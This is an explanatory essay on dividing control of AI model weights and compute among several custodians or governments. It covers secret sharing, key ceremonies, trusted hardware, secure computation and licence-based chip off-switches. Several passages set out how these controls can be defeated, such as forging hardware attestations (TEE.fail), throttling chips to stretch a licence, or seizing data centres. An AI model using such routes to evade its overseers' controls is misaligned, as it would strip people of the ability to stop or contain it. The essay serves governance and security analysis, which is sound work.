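Custodians 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from custodian 1's share gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Custodians 2 and 3 also get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from custodian 2's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Custodians 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so the difference between their shares, 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, is twice the slope. The slope is therefore 3 and the key is 7.

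A single custodian learns nothing about the key from their share. Custodian 1 knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10; if the key were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely. The share therefore doesn't make any key more probable than another, however much computing power the custodian has.

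For a threshold of three, the person dividing the key adds an x² term with another random coefficient, because it takes three points to determine such a curve. Each further term raises the threshold by one. Real systems use the same method with numbers dozens of digits long.

Custodians can also renew their shares without changing the key. If they add 2x to the line, it becomes 7 + 5x and the shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole custodian 1's old share (10) and later steals custodian 2's new one (6) would calculate a key of 3 instead of 7. This works only if the custodians delete their old shares.

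Whoever forms the line knows the key and could secretly keep it. Custodians can avoid this by generating the key jointly, each contributing random numbers that the others never see. Even then, the company that encrypts the weights may still have an unencrypted copy.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes the key easier to use but also easier to steal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five custodians has a 90 per cent chance of being available for a proper request and a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that a thief or conspirator obtains its share. We assume at first that the custodians are independent.

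With a threshold of three, a proper request succeeds if three, four or five custodians are available. There are ten ways to choose three of the five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the chance that at least three are compromised, which is 0.0086. The other thresholds follow in the same way.

| Custodians required | Proper request succeeds | Attacker obtains the key |
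|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five shares instead of three makes theft about 860 times less likely, but about two in five proper requests then fail. It also makes permanent loss more likely. If one custodian destroys its share and nobody has a backup, the key is lost, and so are the weights if every copy is encrypted. With a threshold of three, the custodians can lose two shares and still recover the key, but no single custodian has a veto, because blocking a request takes three refusals. The same calculation applies to larger bodies, such as one bound by the two-thirds rule that the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed.

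A weakness shared by all the custodians can remove most of the protection of a high threshold. Suppose all five store their shares with the same software, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in it exposes every share at once. With a threshold of five, the chance of theft rises from 0.001 per cent to about 2 per cent. With a threshold of three, it rises from 0.86 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. The stricter rule is then only slightly safer, but it is still far more likely to leave the key unavailable when it is needed.

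In the extreme case, the five custodians are always compromised together and always available together. Theft then has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and a proper request a 90 per cent chance, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of five, the key is easier to use than it would be if custodians failed independently, because their failures fall on the same days. As with Pakistan's storage sites, adding similar custodians therefore helps less than choosing ones with different equipment and employers.

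### The internet's key ceremonies

Several organizations already use thresholds to guard important keys. The best documented case is the key for the "root zone", the top-level directory of the internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Computers use digital signatures to check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from this key. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, has guarded the key since 2010 at two sites, in Virginia and California.

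About four times a year, people gather at one of the sites to use the key. The key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that can sign data without revealing the key and is designed to erase it if someone breaks in. ICANN staff control the safes. Each site has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and at least three must attend. Each officer has a metal key to a deposit box inside one of the safes, and the boxes hold the smart cards that activate the module. An administrator follows a published script while a witness keeps a record and cameras broadcast the event.

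Under the original arrangement, seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must cooperate to restore a backup if the modules fail. With the invented chances used above, a three-of-seven rule would leave the key available 99.98 per cent of the time and compromised 2.6 per cent. For a five-of-seven rule, the figures are 97.4 and 0.018 per cent. ICANN can accept the lower threshold for routine use because three dishonest officers would still have to get past its staff and safes. Emergency recovery should be rare, so the difficulty of assembling five people matters less.

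In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony in California because the lock on a safe had failed. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place a few days late. The delay did no harm because each ceremony normally prepares signatures for a later three-month period. But all the officers depended on that safe, so a lower threshold would not have helped if it had stayed shut.

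The coronavirus pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later. Officers couldn't travel, so some sent their metal keys to ICANN staff and watched by video. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of three. For that ceremony, custody was no longer physically divided, because ICANN had both the safes and enough keys to open the boxes inside them. The officers had agreed to this, and people outside ICANN were watching.

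Even in normal times, ICANN's staff could presumably drill the deposit boxes the way the locksmith drilled the safe. The officers' strongest protection may be that a break-in would leave visible damage and a gap in the records.

### Consent given once

The root key never leaves its module, and its signatures expire. If enough officers refused to attend, no valid signatures would remain within months. Custodians of an AI model's key lose this kind of control once they decrypt the weights.

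A chip can't do ordinary arithmetic with encrypted weights. When three of five custodians supply their shares, a computer combines them to recover the key and decrypts the file. All the weights are then readable in a machine's memory, and an administrator with access to that memory can copy them and run them elsewhere. If the custodians later object to how the company uses the model, they can refuse to decrypt the file again, but the company can keep using the readable copy. Changing the key doesn't affect that copy.

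Inspectors can check whether a nuclear core has been returned, but nobody can prove that every stray copy of an AI model is gone. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021), a paper about software for analysing private data, describes the same difficulty with datasets.

A divided key works best for a model that stays in storage. If a company decides not to release a dangerous model but wants to preserve it for research, custodians can keep it encrypted for years and decide separately on each request to open it. A model that serves millions of users is always decrypted on thousands of chips, and machines restart at all hours. The company can't assemble the custodians for each restart, so it will want the key available to its own systems. The custodians' consent to that arrangement then covers everything the company does with the model.

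Connecting the model to customers adds another risk. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody could extract its weights. He said cryptographers have decades of experience showing that using a good key many millions of times doesn't reveal it, but there is no comparable record for AI models.

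### Releasing the key only to approved software

One response is to allow only a particular program, running on a particular kind of chip, to access the decrypted weights. Such chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed report that identifies the program running in that area.

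The custodians would approve a specific program instead of trusting the company with the key. They would first inspect the program and agree on its digital fingerprint. When the company starts the program, the chip reports the fingerprint, and each custodian checks it before sending a share of the key. Each share is encrypted so that only the protected area can read it. The program combines the shares, decrypts the weights and answers users' questions, but contains no instruction for exporting the weights.

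The custodians can also have the program delete the weights and stop unless enough of them renew their permission every day. A refusal would take effect within a day, much as the root zone's signatures eventually expire. If at least three of five custodians had to renew, and each was available 90 per cent of the time, renewal would fail on about three days a year. If all five had to renew, the model would be out of service on about 150 days a year. A grace period would reduce these interruptions, but it would also give the company the same extra time to run the model after a refusal.

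In 2025, Reuel and colleagues described shared control through such hardware as hypothetical and called for demonstrations. It was uncertain whether the hardware could reliably prove which chip was running or what data it was processing. They also noted that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, had a protected environment, but that most systems could not extend the protection across several chips in a cluster, as large models require. Nvidia says its next generation of chips, Blackwell, also protects the links between chips.

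Whoever houses the machine may also attack it physically. Manufacturers can wrap a chip in packaging that shows damage or causes the chip to erase its secrets, but AI chips are hard to enclose because they need powerful cooling and fast connections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on protected environments. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secrets that let them forge attestations from Intel processors. If a company could forge attestations this way, custodians would send their shares to a program they had never approved, because every check would seem to have succeeded.

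The chip's manufacturer also becomes part of the arrangement, even if nobody intended it, because it controls the secrets that make attestations trustworthy and could probably produce a false one. A list of the groups able to decrypt the model should therefore include one made up of the manufacturer, whoever has the encrypted file, and the custodians who would rely on the false attestation. Government custodians from rival countries might struggle to agree on a manufacturer they all trust.

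### Computing without putting the weights together

Secure multiparty computation runs the model without a decrypted copy of its weights. Each custodian's server holds a random-looking share of every weight, and the servers compute the model's answer without combining the shares.

Suppose one weight is 4 and the two servers hold the shares 9 and 6, which add up to 4 modulo 11. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, the first server calculates 9 × 5, which is 1 modulo 11, and the second calculates 6 × 5, which is 8. Their results add up to 9, the same as 4 × 5 modulo 11, but neither server has learned the weight. This is *additive* sharing, in which the weight can be recovered only from all the shares.

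Later steps are harder because the activations are now divided too. To multiply a divided weight by a divided activation, the servers need products of one server's share with the other's, which neither can calculate alone. The servers get these products by exchanging masked numbers and using up random values prepared in advance. Steps other than multiplication and addition, such as comparing numbers, need many more messages.

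*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) describes a way to divide a model among custodians. A gateway server has the first few layers, and each remote server has an additive share of the weights in the remaining layers. Every remote server takes part in each calculation, so any of them can stop the model halfway through an answer. A stolen share is also less useful than a stolen block of layers, because one share of a weight contains no information about that weight.

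Homomorphic encryption, a related method, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Reuel and colleagues suggest encrypting a model this way, so that the company could run it as often as it liked but could read each answer only after all the custodians had used their keys to decrypt it. In the version Chen and Khisti use, each party applies its own part of the key to the answer, and nobody ever assembles the whole key.

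### What secure computation costs in 2025 and 2026

The main obstacle is speed. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks under these protections. The largest model any of them had run with conventional full protection had 13 billion weights, a record from 2024, while public models had passed a trillion. One system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation.

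The table gives published resource requirements for four systems. BumbleBee and NEXUS date from 2025 and PUMA from 2023. The figures for FuseFSS come from *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), and the others come from Das and colleagues.

| System | Weights in the model | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (2026) | 8 billion | 10.6 seconds for one pass over 64 tokens | Two servers, weights public by default |
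| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 832 seconds per token | Two parties, ordinary processors |
| NEXUS (2025) | 7–13 billion range | 52 seconds per token | Four AI chips, 32 requests at once |
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 164 seconds per further token | Three parties, very fast local network |

These figures don't rank the systems fairly. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues found only one that researchers could compare directly. NEXUS needs about 28 minutes per token when it handles one request at a time. PUMA's figure leaves out the work of reading the user's question, which is probably why *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for the same system. At the speeds in the table, a 500-token answer would take PUMA about 23 hours and BumbleBee nearly five days.

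FuseFSS looks much faster partly because its time leaves out preparation. The two servers also need 160 gigabytes of random material, which they can use only once. Generating it took 6.6 seconds, and moving it over a ten-gigabit-per-second link would take about two minutes. If whoever generates this material colluded with one of the servers, the two could uncover the protected numbers. The weights are also public in the default setting, where only the user's question is secret. Ma and colleagues say their method also works with divided weights, but the 10.6 seconds was not measured that way.

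Most research in this field aims to hide a user's question from the company that runs the model, so the model's owner may still have all the weights, even if the user never sees them. Custodians need a system that divides the weights among servers, and they should check how many of those servers could together recover them. PUMA needs all three of its servers to run the model, but it gives each server two of the three pieces of every number, so any two servers could combine their pieces and recover the weights.

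A hostile custodian might also cheat by sending false numbers, either to learn more or to spoil the answer. The designers of 55 of the 62 systems assume that every party follows the instructions, even if it tries to learn what it can from the messages. Only four systems clearly guard against cheating, including the three-party system in *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025).

Keeping the parties independent also slows the calculation. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that collusion is hard to rule out when the parties' servers are in one building under one provider's control. But moving the servers apart adds delay to every exchange. For BERT-base, an older model with 110 million weights, Ma and colleagues measured a calculation time of 1.1 seconds with both servers' chips in their test setup. They estimate 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer-distance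 one.

Adding custodians increases the delay further. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, excluding network time. Shamir's method would suit a rule such as three of five, but Li, Hao and Chen (2026) report in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* that machine-learning protocols based on it require a lot of communication between the parties.

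Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-weight model would take between about two minutes and several hours to produce each token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. They extrapolated from measurements of much smaller models, but the method would be too slow for a chatbot even if their estimates were ten times too high. It might suit a rare and important calculation that custodians could leave running for days, such as a safety test of a model that no custodian trusts the others to hold.

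### What AI developers require

AI companies have adopted a simpler rule that requires more than one person to approve access to the weights. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that staff needed approval from several people to reach storage containing model weights, and that these permissions expired after a set time. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 controls. It had recommended two-party control to other developers in 2023.

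Neither company said that any of the approvers had to come from outside. The rule makes theft harder for a single employee, or for a hacker using one employee's account. It doesn't restrain the company itself, which employs everyone whose approval is needed and can change the rule. The company can act without any other institution, as Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division could if it held both the warheads and the launchers.

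The US National Security Agency made a similar change after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked many secret documents in 2013. AI Frontiers reports that two authorized people now have to sign off on decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks. Both are inside the system that the rule protects, which is reasonable for guarding against another Snowden but would help much less if the agency's leaders gave an improper order.

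A company could strengthen its rule by requiring one of the approvals to come from a government institute or another independent body. The outside approver would also need a share of the key, since the company's administrators could bypass an approval that existed only in the company's software. Nevo thinks most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the complete weights of the most advanced models, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. An outside approver could probably keep up with requests to copy the weights to a new site or give someone direct access to them, but not with a request for every server restart.

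## Dividing the computers that run an AI model

A company that has decrypted a model's weights no longer needs the people who hold the key, but it still needs computer chips to run the model, just as a warhead in a depot needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it. Custodians who control the chips could therefore stop the model even after a thief has copied its weights, unless the thief has other chips that can run it.

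### The hardware for one copy and for many

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. An operator would probably use 16, in two servers of eight, to leave room for working data. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them is enough. Such a server fits in one rack and draws about 14 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. AI companies don't publish the size of their best models, which may need several times as much hardware.

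Serving the public takes far more hardware. If one server can answer 200 people at once (an invented figure), 10 million simultaneous users would need 50,000 servers, or 400,000 chips. The servers alone would draw 700 megawatts, about two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Governments can find sites of that size and guard them. AI Frontiers suggests data centres with thick walls, armed guards and no outside network connection. Infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 possible controls. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and a single server gives off too little heat to stand out. Control over compute is therefore most useful against activities that need many chips.

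### Data centres in several countries

One way to divide compute is to put the data centres in several countries. A host government can shut down its own site within minutes if the operator obeys an order to cut the power. The effect on the model depends on what the remaining sites can do on their own.

If four countries each have a quarter of the chips and a complete copy of the weights, and one withdraws, the other three can keep running the model with 75 per cent of the capacity. Users might notice only slower answers. A single country can stop a task only if the task needs more chips than the other three have together.

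| Share of all chips that the task needs | Countries that must refuse to stop it |
|---|---|
| 80% | One of four |
| 60% | Two of four |
| 40% | Three of four |
| 20% | All four |

Each country may therefore have a veto over training a very large new model but none over everyday use of an existing one. The table assumes that distant sites can work on the same task. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, but the largest of these is a hundredth the size of the model above. If a training run has to take place at one site, only the host of that site can stop it.

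Any site with a complete copy of the model can also run it alone. If its host wants to keep using the model after the other hosts have withdrawn, they can't prevent it by closing their own data centres. They could if each site held only one block of the weights, but the model would then run more slowly, as described earlier.

### Chips that stop without a new licence

Foreign governments can't reliably switch off a distant chip by sending it a signal, because the chip's owner can block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only dependable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip then stops unless it receives a message renewing the licence, so the owner gains nothing by blocking messages.

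*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build this into a chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control an essential operation. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and prevents its operation from running. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever issues licences. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block increases its allowance if the signature is valid. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops the operation again when the allowance reaches zero. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the block generates a new number each time.

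A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. This many blocks would make the chip hard to unlock, because an attacker must disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

Several governments could share the power to issue licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of them, or require signatures from a majority or from all. As with a divided key, the number of signatures required determines how many governments must refuse the next licence to stop the chips.

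A refusal takes effect only when the current allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips before engineers can repair it or carry the licences in by hand. With a seven-day licence, the chips would stop an average of three and a half days after a refusal. But the allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so an owner who expects a refusal could run the chips at a tenth of their speed and make a week's allowance last ten weeks. Issuing smaller allowances more often would shorten the delay but cause more interruptions.

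The allowance also resets to zero whenever a chip loses power. After a power cut, a data centre would need a new licence for every chip before it could do any work, so the governments would have to automate their signatures. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never work again, because the matching public key is part of their circuitry.

Petrie and colleagues propose a different design, in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This *guarantee processor* could apply more selective rules, such as requiring several governments' approval for large training runs only. It could also block the chip unless the owner installs approved software every three months, but a government that withheld the update might have to wait three months for the chip to stop. Ansari considers one enclosure easier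 to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole control would fail if someone defeated the single processor inside it.

### Permission to start and power to stop

Some proposals require several parties to sign before a large training run begins. After signing, they have no further say unless the chips also need renewed licences. Ansari rates this kind of joint approval as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and its supporters haven't decided what should happen if a signatory doesn't reply.

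Parties can also share a shutdown control. For example, each could station staff at the data centre with access to the main power switches. Any party can shut the model down if each may switch off the power alone, but if all must agree, a single party can keep the model running by refusing. The table compares these rules with licensing for a group of five parties.

| Rule | Who can stop the model | Who can keep it running | If nobody answers | Time to stop |
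|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must renew the licence | Any one | All five together | It stops | Until the allowance runs out |
| Three of five must renew | Any three | Any three | It stops | Until the allowance runs out |
| Any one may shut it down | Any one | All five together | It keeps running | Minutes |
| Three of five must vote to shut it down | Any three | Any three | It keeps running | Minutes after the vote |
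| All five must vote to shut it down | All five together | Any one | It keeps running | Minutes after the vote |

Three of five governments can stop the model whether the rule requires three votes to renew its licence or three votes to shut it down. If communications fail, however, the model stops under the renewal rule once its licence expires, but keeps running under the shutdown rule. An enemy who wants to disable a model that needs licences only has to cut the governments off for long enough. If stopping the model requires a vote, an enemy who wants a dangerous model to keep running can do the same. The parties have to decide which failure they fear more, as nuclear states do when they weigh "always" against "never".

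An AI project can have different rules for starting and stopping work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a single US government project to build AI that equals or exceeds people at every mental task. A board would have to approve the training of each new model, but either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The board, staff and leadership would all work for the same government, so the plan doesn't divide custody between independent organizations.

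Independent governments could still copy the principle by requiring all five to approve a training run and letting any one of them halt it. One government might then halt the project repeatedly to extract concessions from the others. To limit this, they could let a single government stop the machines for up to three days and require three votes for a longer halt.

Whether a shutdown control works also depends on who can physically reach the machines. Staff at the site can cut the power, but a foreign official who can only telephone needs the operator to obey. Ansari finds that writers have suggested sharing the ability to disable chips among several jurisdictions, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

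### What companies have built and lawmakers have proposed

The fastest control in regular use belongs to cloud companies, which can suspend a customer's account and cut off its access to their chips. A single company makes that decision, and the suspension has no effect on customers who own their machines or can rent from a competitor.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their own servers and that reports where each chip is and how well it is working. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it can't disable a chip, and operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the US government could audit them. The tool already covered more than 100,000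 chips, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to passing, also deals with location. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

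Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's association had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Their reported remarks are weak evidence that licensing would work, because they were about tracking and the representatives put nothing in writing. If the US government alone issued the licences, it would be the only custodian.

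*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" under which a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the licences. This would divide control between countries only if the treaty body issued the licences and its members had to vote on renewals.

Some components of a licensing system already exist. The H100 checks that its internal software carries a valid signature. It also counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner with access to the chip's internal software might be able to alter them. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later. Ansari cites RAND, which compares these processors to a scheme in which an AI chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires.

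Petrie's security blocks and the sealed enclosure exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls of this kind, and that another four years would pass before enough of the chips were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, anyone denied a licence could look for older chips that don't need one.

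### Objections about security and abuse

Nvidia opposes remote off-switches. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* quotes Nvidia's security chief, who wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". He was responding to suspicion in Beijing, where officials had summoned the company to show that its H20 chips had no backdoors.

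Petrie and colleagues answer part of this objection by proposing to publish their whole design so that buyers could inspect it. Even then, anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie recommends splitting control of the keys among independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

An attacker could also alter the chips. Petrie argues that this would take thousands of precise edits per chip, on features too small for most editing tools. He mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without permission, and he treats stopping a national government as a more ambitious goal. A method that took a month per chip would be too slow to unlock a data centre, but it could unlock an eight-chip server in eight months.

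Licensing would also give the issuers a lot of power. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one country disable their computers. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to watch individuals who use chips for legitimate purposes. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse" and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also propose letting chips do some kinds of work without a licence, including anything that runs on a small enough cluster.

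That exemption would protect universities and small companies, but it would be hard to set. A cluster of eight chips is tiny by industry standards, yet it may be enough to run a copy of a very capable model. The chips also can't detect what the work is for. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

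### When the host government seizes the machines

A data centre is always within reach of its host government. That government can send police to the site, arrest the managers and order the engineers to keep working. It can also stop the site at any time by cutting off the electricity, whatever the other parties have agreed.

Whether a host that seizes the site can run it alone depends on what the other parties still control. If the chips need no licence and the weights are already decrypted, the host can use the model from the first day. If the chips need licences from foreign governments, the host can use them only until the allowance runs out. It could stretch the allowance by running the chips slowly, but would still get only days or weeks of use unless its engineers found a way around the security blocks.

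Petrie and colleagues recommend chips that react to tampering, in case an untrusted government seizes them. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secrets and could also blow microscopic fuses that destroy the chip. This would make it harder to extract the weights or the chip's own keys. A government could still leave the enclosures closed and make the staff run the model as usual, so the licence's expiry would matter more than the tamper protection.

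The American bombs in Europe present a similar problem. A host government could surround the base with its own troops, but it would have to get past armed American guards to reach a bomb. Foreign governments are less likely to station soldiers at a commercial data centre. The computers there would be protected mostly by their hardware, and no company has yet built hardware that is known to withstand a state with months of undisturbed access.

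### Where the comparison with delivery systems weakens

The hardware needed to run a stolen model can shrink over time, whereas a warhead in a depot stays the same weight. Engineers find ways to store weights in less space, each generation of chips has more memory, and developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the hardware needed for a given level of ability halved every year (an assumption for illustration), a model that needed 64 chips would need eight after three years and one after six. Custodians who began by guarding a few large data centres would eventually have to control ordinary office computers.

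States that make chips can also leave the arrangement. Petrie and colleagues note that such a state could go back to making chips without the controls, though building up a large supply would take time. A state that makes missiles could do the same with missiles, but chip factories also supply a huge civilian market, so new chips attract less suspicion than new missiles.

The number of copies needed to do harm therefore affects how easily others can prevent it. A government that wanted millions of copies working on weapons research would need large sites, which other countries could find and perhaps refuse to license. A criminal group that wanted one copy to search for software flaws might need only one server, which it could hide in a rented room.

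## Testing an arrangement: who can refuse, and what their refusal stops

Six questions bring out most of the weaknesses in a plan for divided custody, whether the plan concerns warheads or an AI model.

1. What do the custodians divide between them? Write down every part that someone needs for use, including any spare core or old backup of the weights.
2. Which groups have all the parts between them? Count what each group could obtain within a stated time, even if the rules forbid it.
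3. Who appoints the custodians, and who can replace them? If the person most likely to give an improper order can dismiss a custodian who refuses, the refusal may last only until a successor arrives.
4. Do the custodians consent once, or every time someone uses the weapon or model?
5. What happens if a custodian dies, loses contact or shuts down?
6. How would outsiders find out about a second copy or a secret assembly?

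The answers can change when a crew mounts a warhead or engineers load a model onto a server, so the list is worth going through again at each stage.

### A project with nine founding states

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is a useful test case because it is unusually concrete. In it, MacAskill proposes that a group of governments together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. He published the plan in January 2026 as unfinished work that he doesn't intend to pursue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to make AI safe.

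Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an AGI project that the United States would run from day to day, with the other countries having real influence over a small number of decisions. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. The project is modeled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a company created by the US government managed Intelsat for its first 15 years.

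MacAskill would give each founding country a part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and two-thirds of them (six of nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. MacAskill wants the encryption and the switches mainly to guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI.

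### Votes and shares

Voting power depends on equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models on their own would share 10 per cent, and other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A major decision, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could block any major decision, because all the others together hold only 48 per cent of the votes, but it would need five other founders to pass one. MacAskill thinks the American majority is necessary because he doubts the United States would join on weaker terms.

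The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies may buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the treaty counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. MacAskill presumably didn't intend this, and restoring the founders' agreement would fix it. But even under the draft, the United States couldn't decrypt the weights without five other founders, however many votes it had.

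Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 don't include the United States. Six allies could also use the decryption rule to decrypt and run a model that the United States had voted to keep locked, if they had the encrypted file and enough chips. They would have the chips, since half the data centres would be on allied territory, but MacAskill doesn't specify who stores the file. In a footnote he suggests Shamir's method, which could divide a short key instead of the weights. In that case, if only American data centres stored the encrypted file, six allies could recover the key but would have no file to decrypt.

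### Six of nine, with and without independence

Suppose, as in the earlier threshold example, that each founder has a 90 per cent chance of being available for a proper request and a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least six are available is:

84 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1³ + 36 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1² + 9 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1 + 0.9⁹ = 0.992

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives a chance of 0.000064, or about 0.006 per cent, that at least six are compromised. The rule is about as easy to satisfy as a three-of-five rule and more than a hundred times safer.

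Real allies are not independent. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rely heavily on American intelligence, so one false American report might persuade all four governments. If they always follow the American lead, the five countries are available together and compromised together. An attacker who has compromised this bloc then needs only one of the other four founders, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or 3.4 per cent. The table shows the effect of different numbers of followers.

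| Founders that always follow the United States | Other founders it still needs | Proper request succeeds | Attacker obtains six shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.2% | 0.006% |
| Two | 3 | 95.2% | 0.16% |
| Four | 1 | 90.0% | 3.4% |
| Five | 0 | 90.0% | 10% |

With four followers, theft becomes more than 500 times as likely. Proper requests also fail more often, because the other four founders can't reach six without the bloc.

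MacAskill is most concerned about an attempt by the United States itself. If each of the other eight founders independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to American pressure, the United States would obtain the five shares it needs about 0.04 per cent of the time. If four of them always follow the United States, it needs only one more share, from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. With the same 10 per cent chance for each of those countries, it would succeed about 34 per cent of the time.

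Those four countries could still block a request, but only if all of them refused, since it takes four refusals. They could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, which MacAskill counts among their bargaining tools for getting the United States to join. After a defection, though, an embargo would mainly affect future data centres, because the chips needed to run the model would already be in American data centres.

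### After the founders have agreed

The founders would consent once, when they decrypt the model. In the defection MacAskill describes, the United States seizes the data centres after the project has created AGI. By then the model would probably be running on American machines, so the United States wouldn't need anyone's share. The company hired to train the model would also have had readable weights throughout training. The other founders would have to rely on the shutdown switches.

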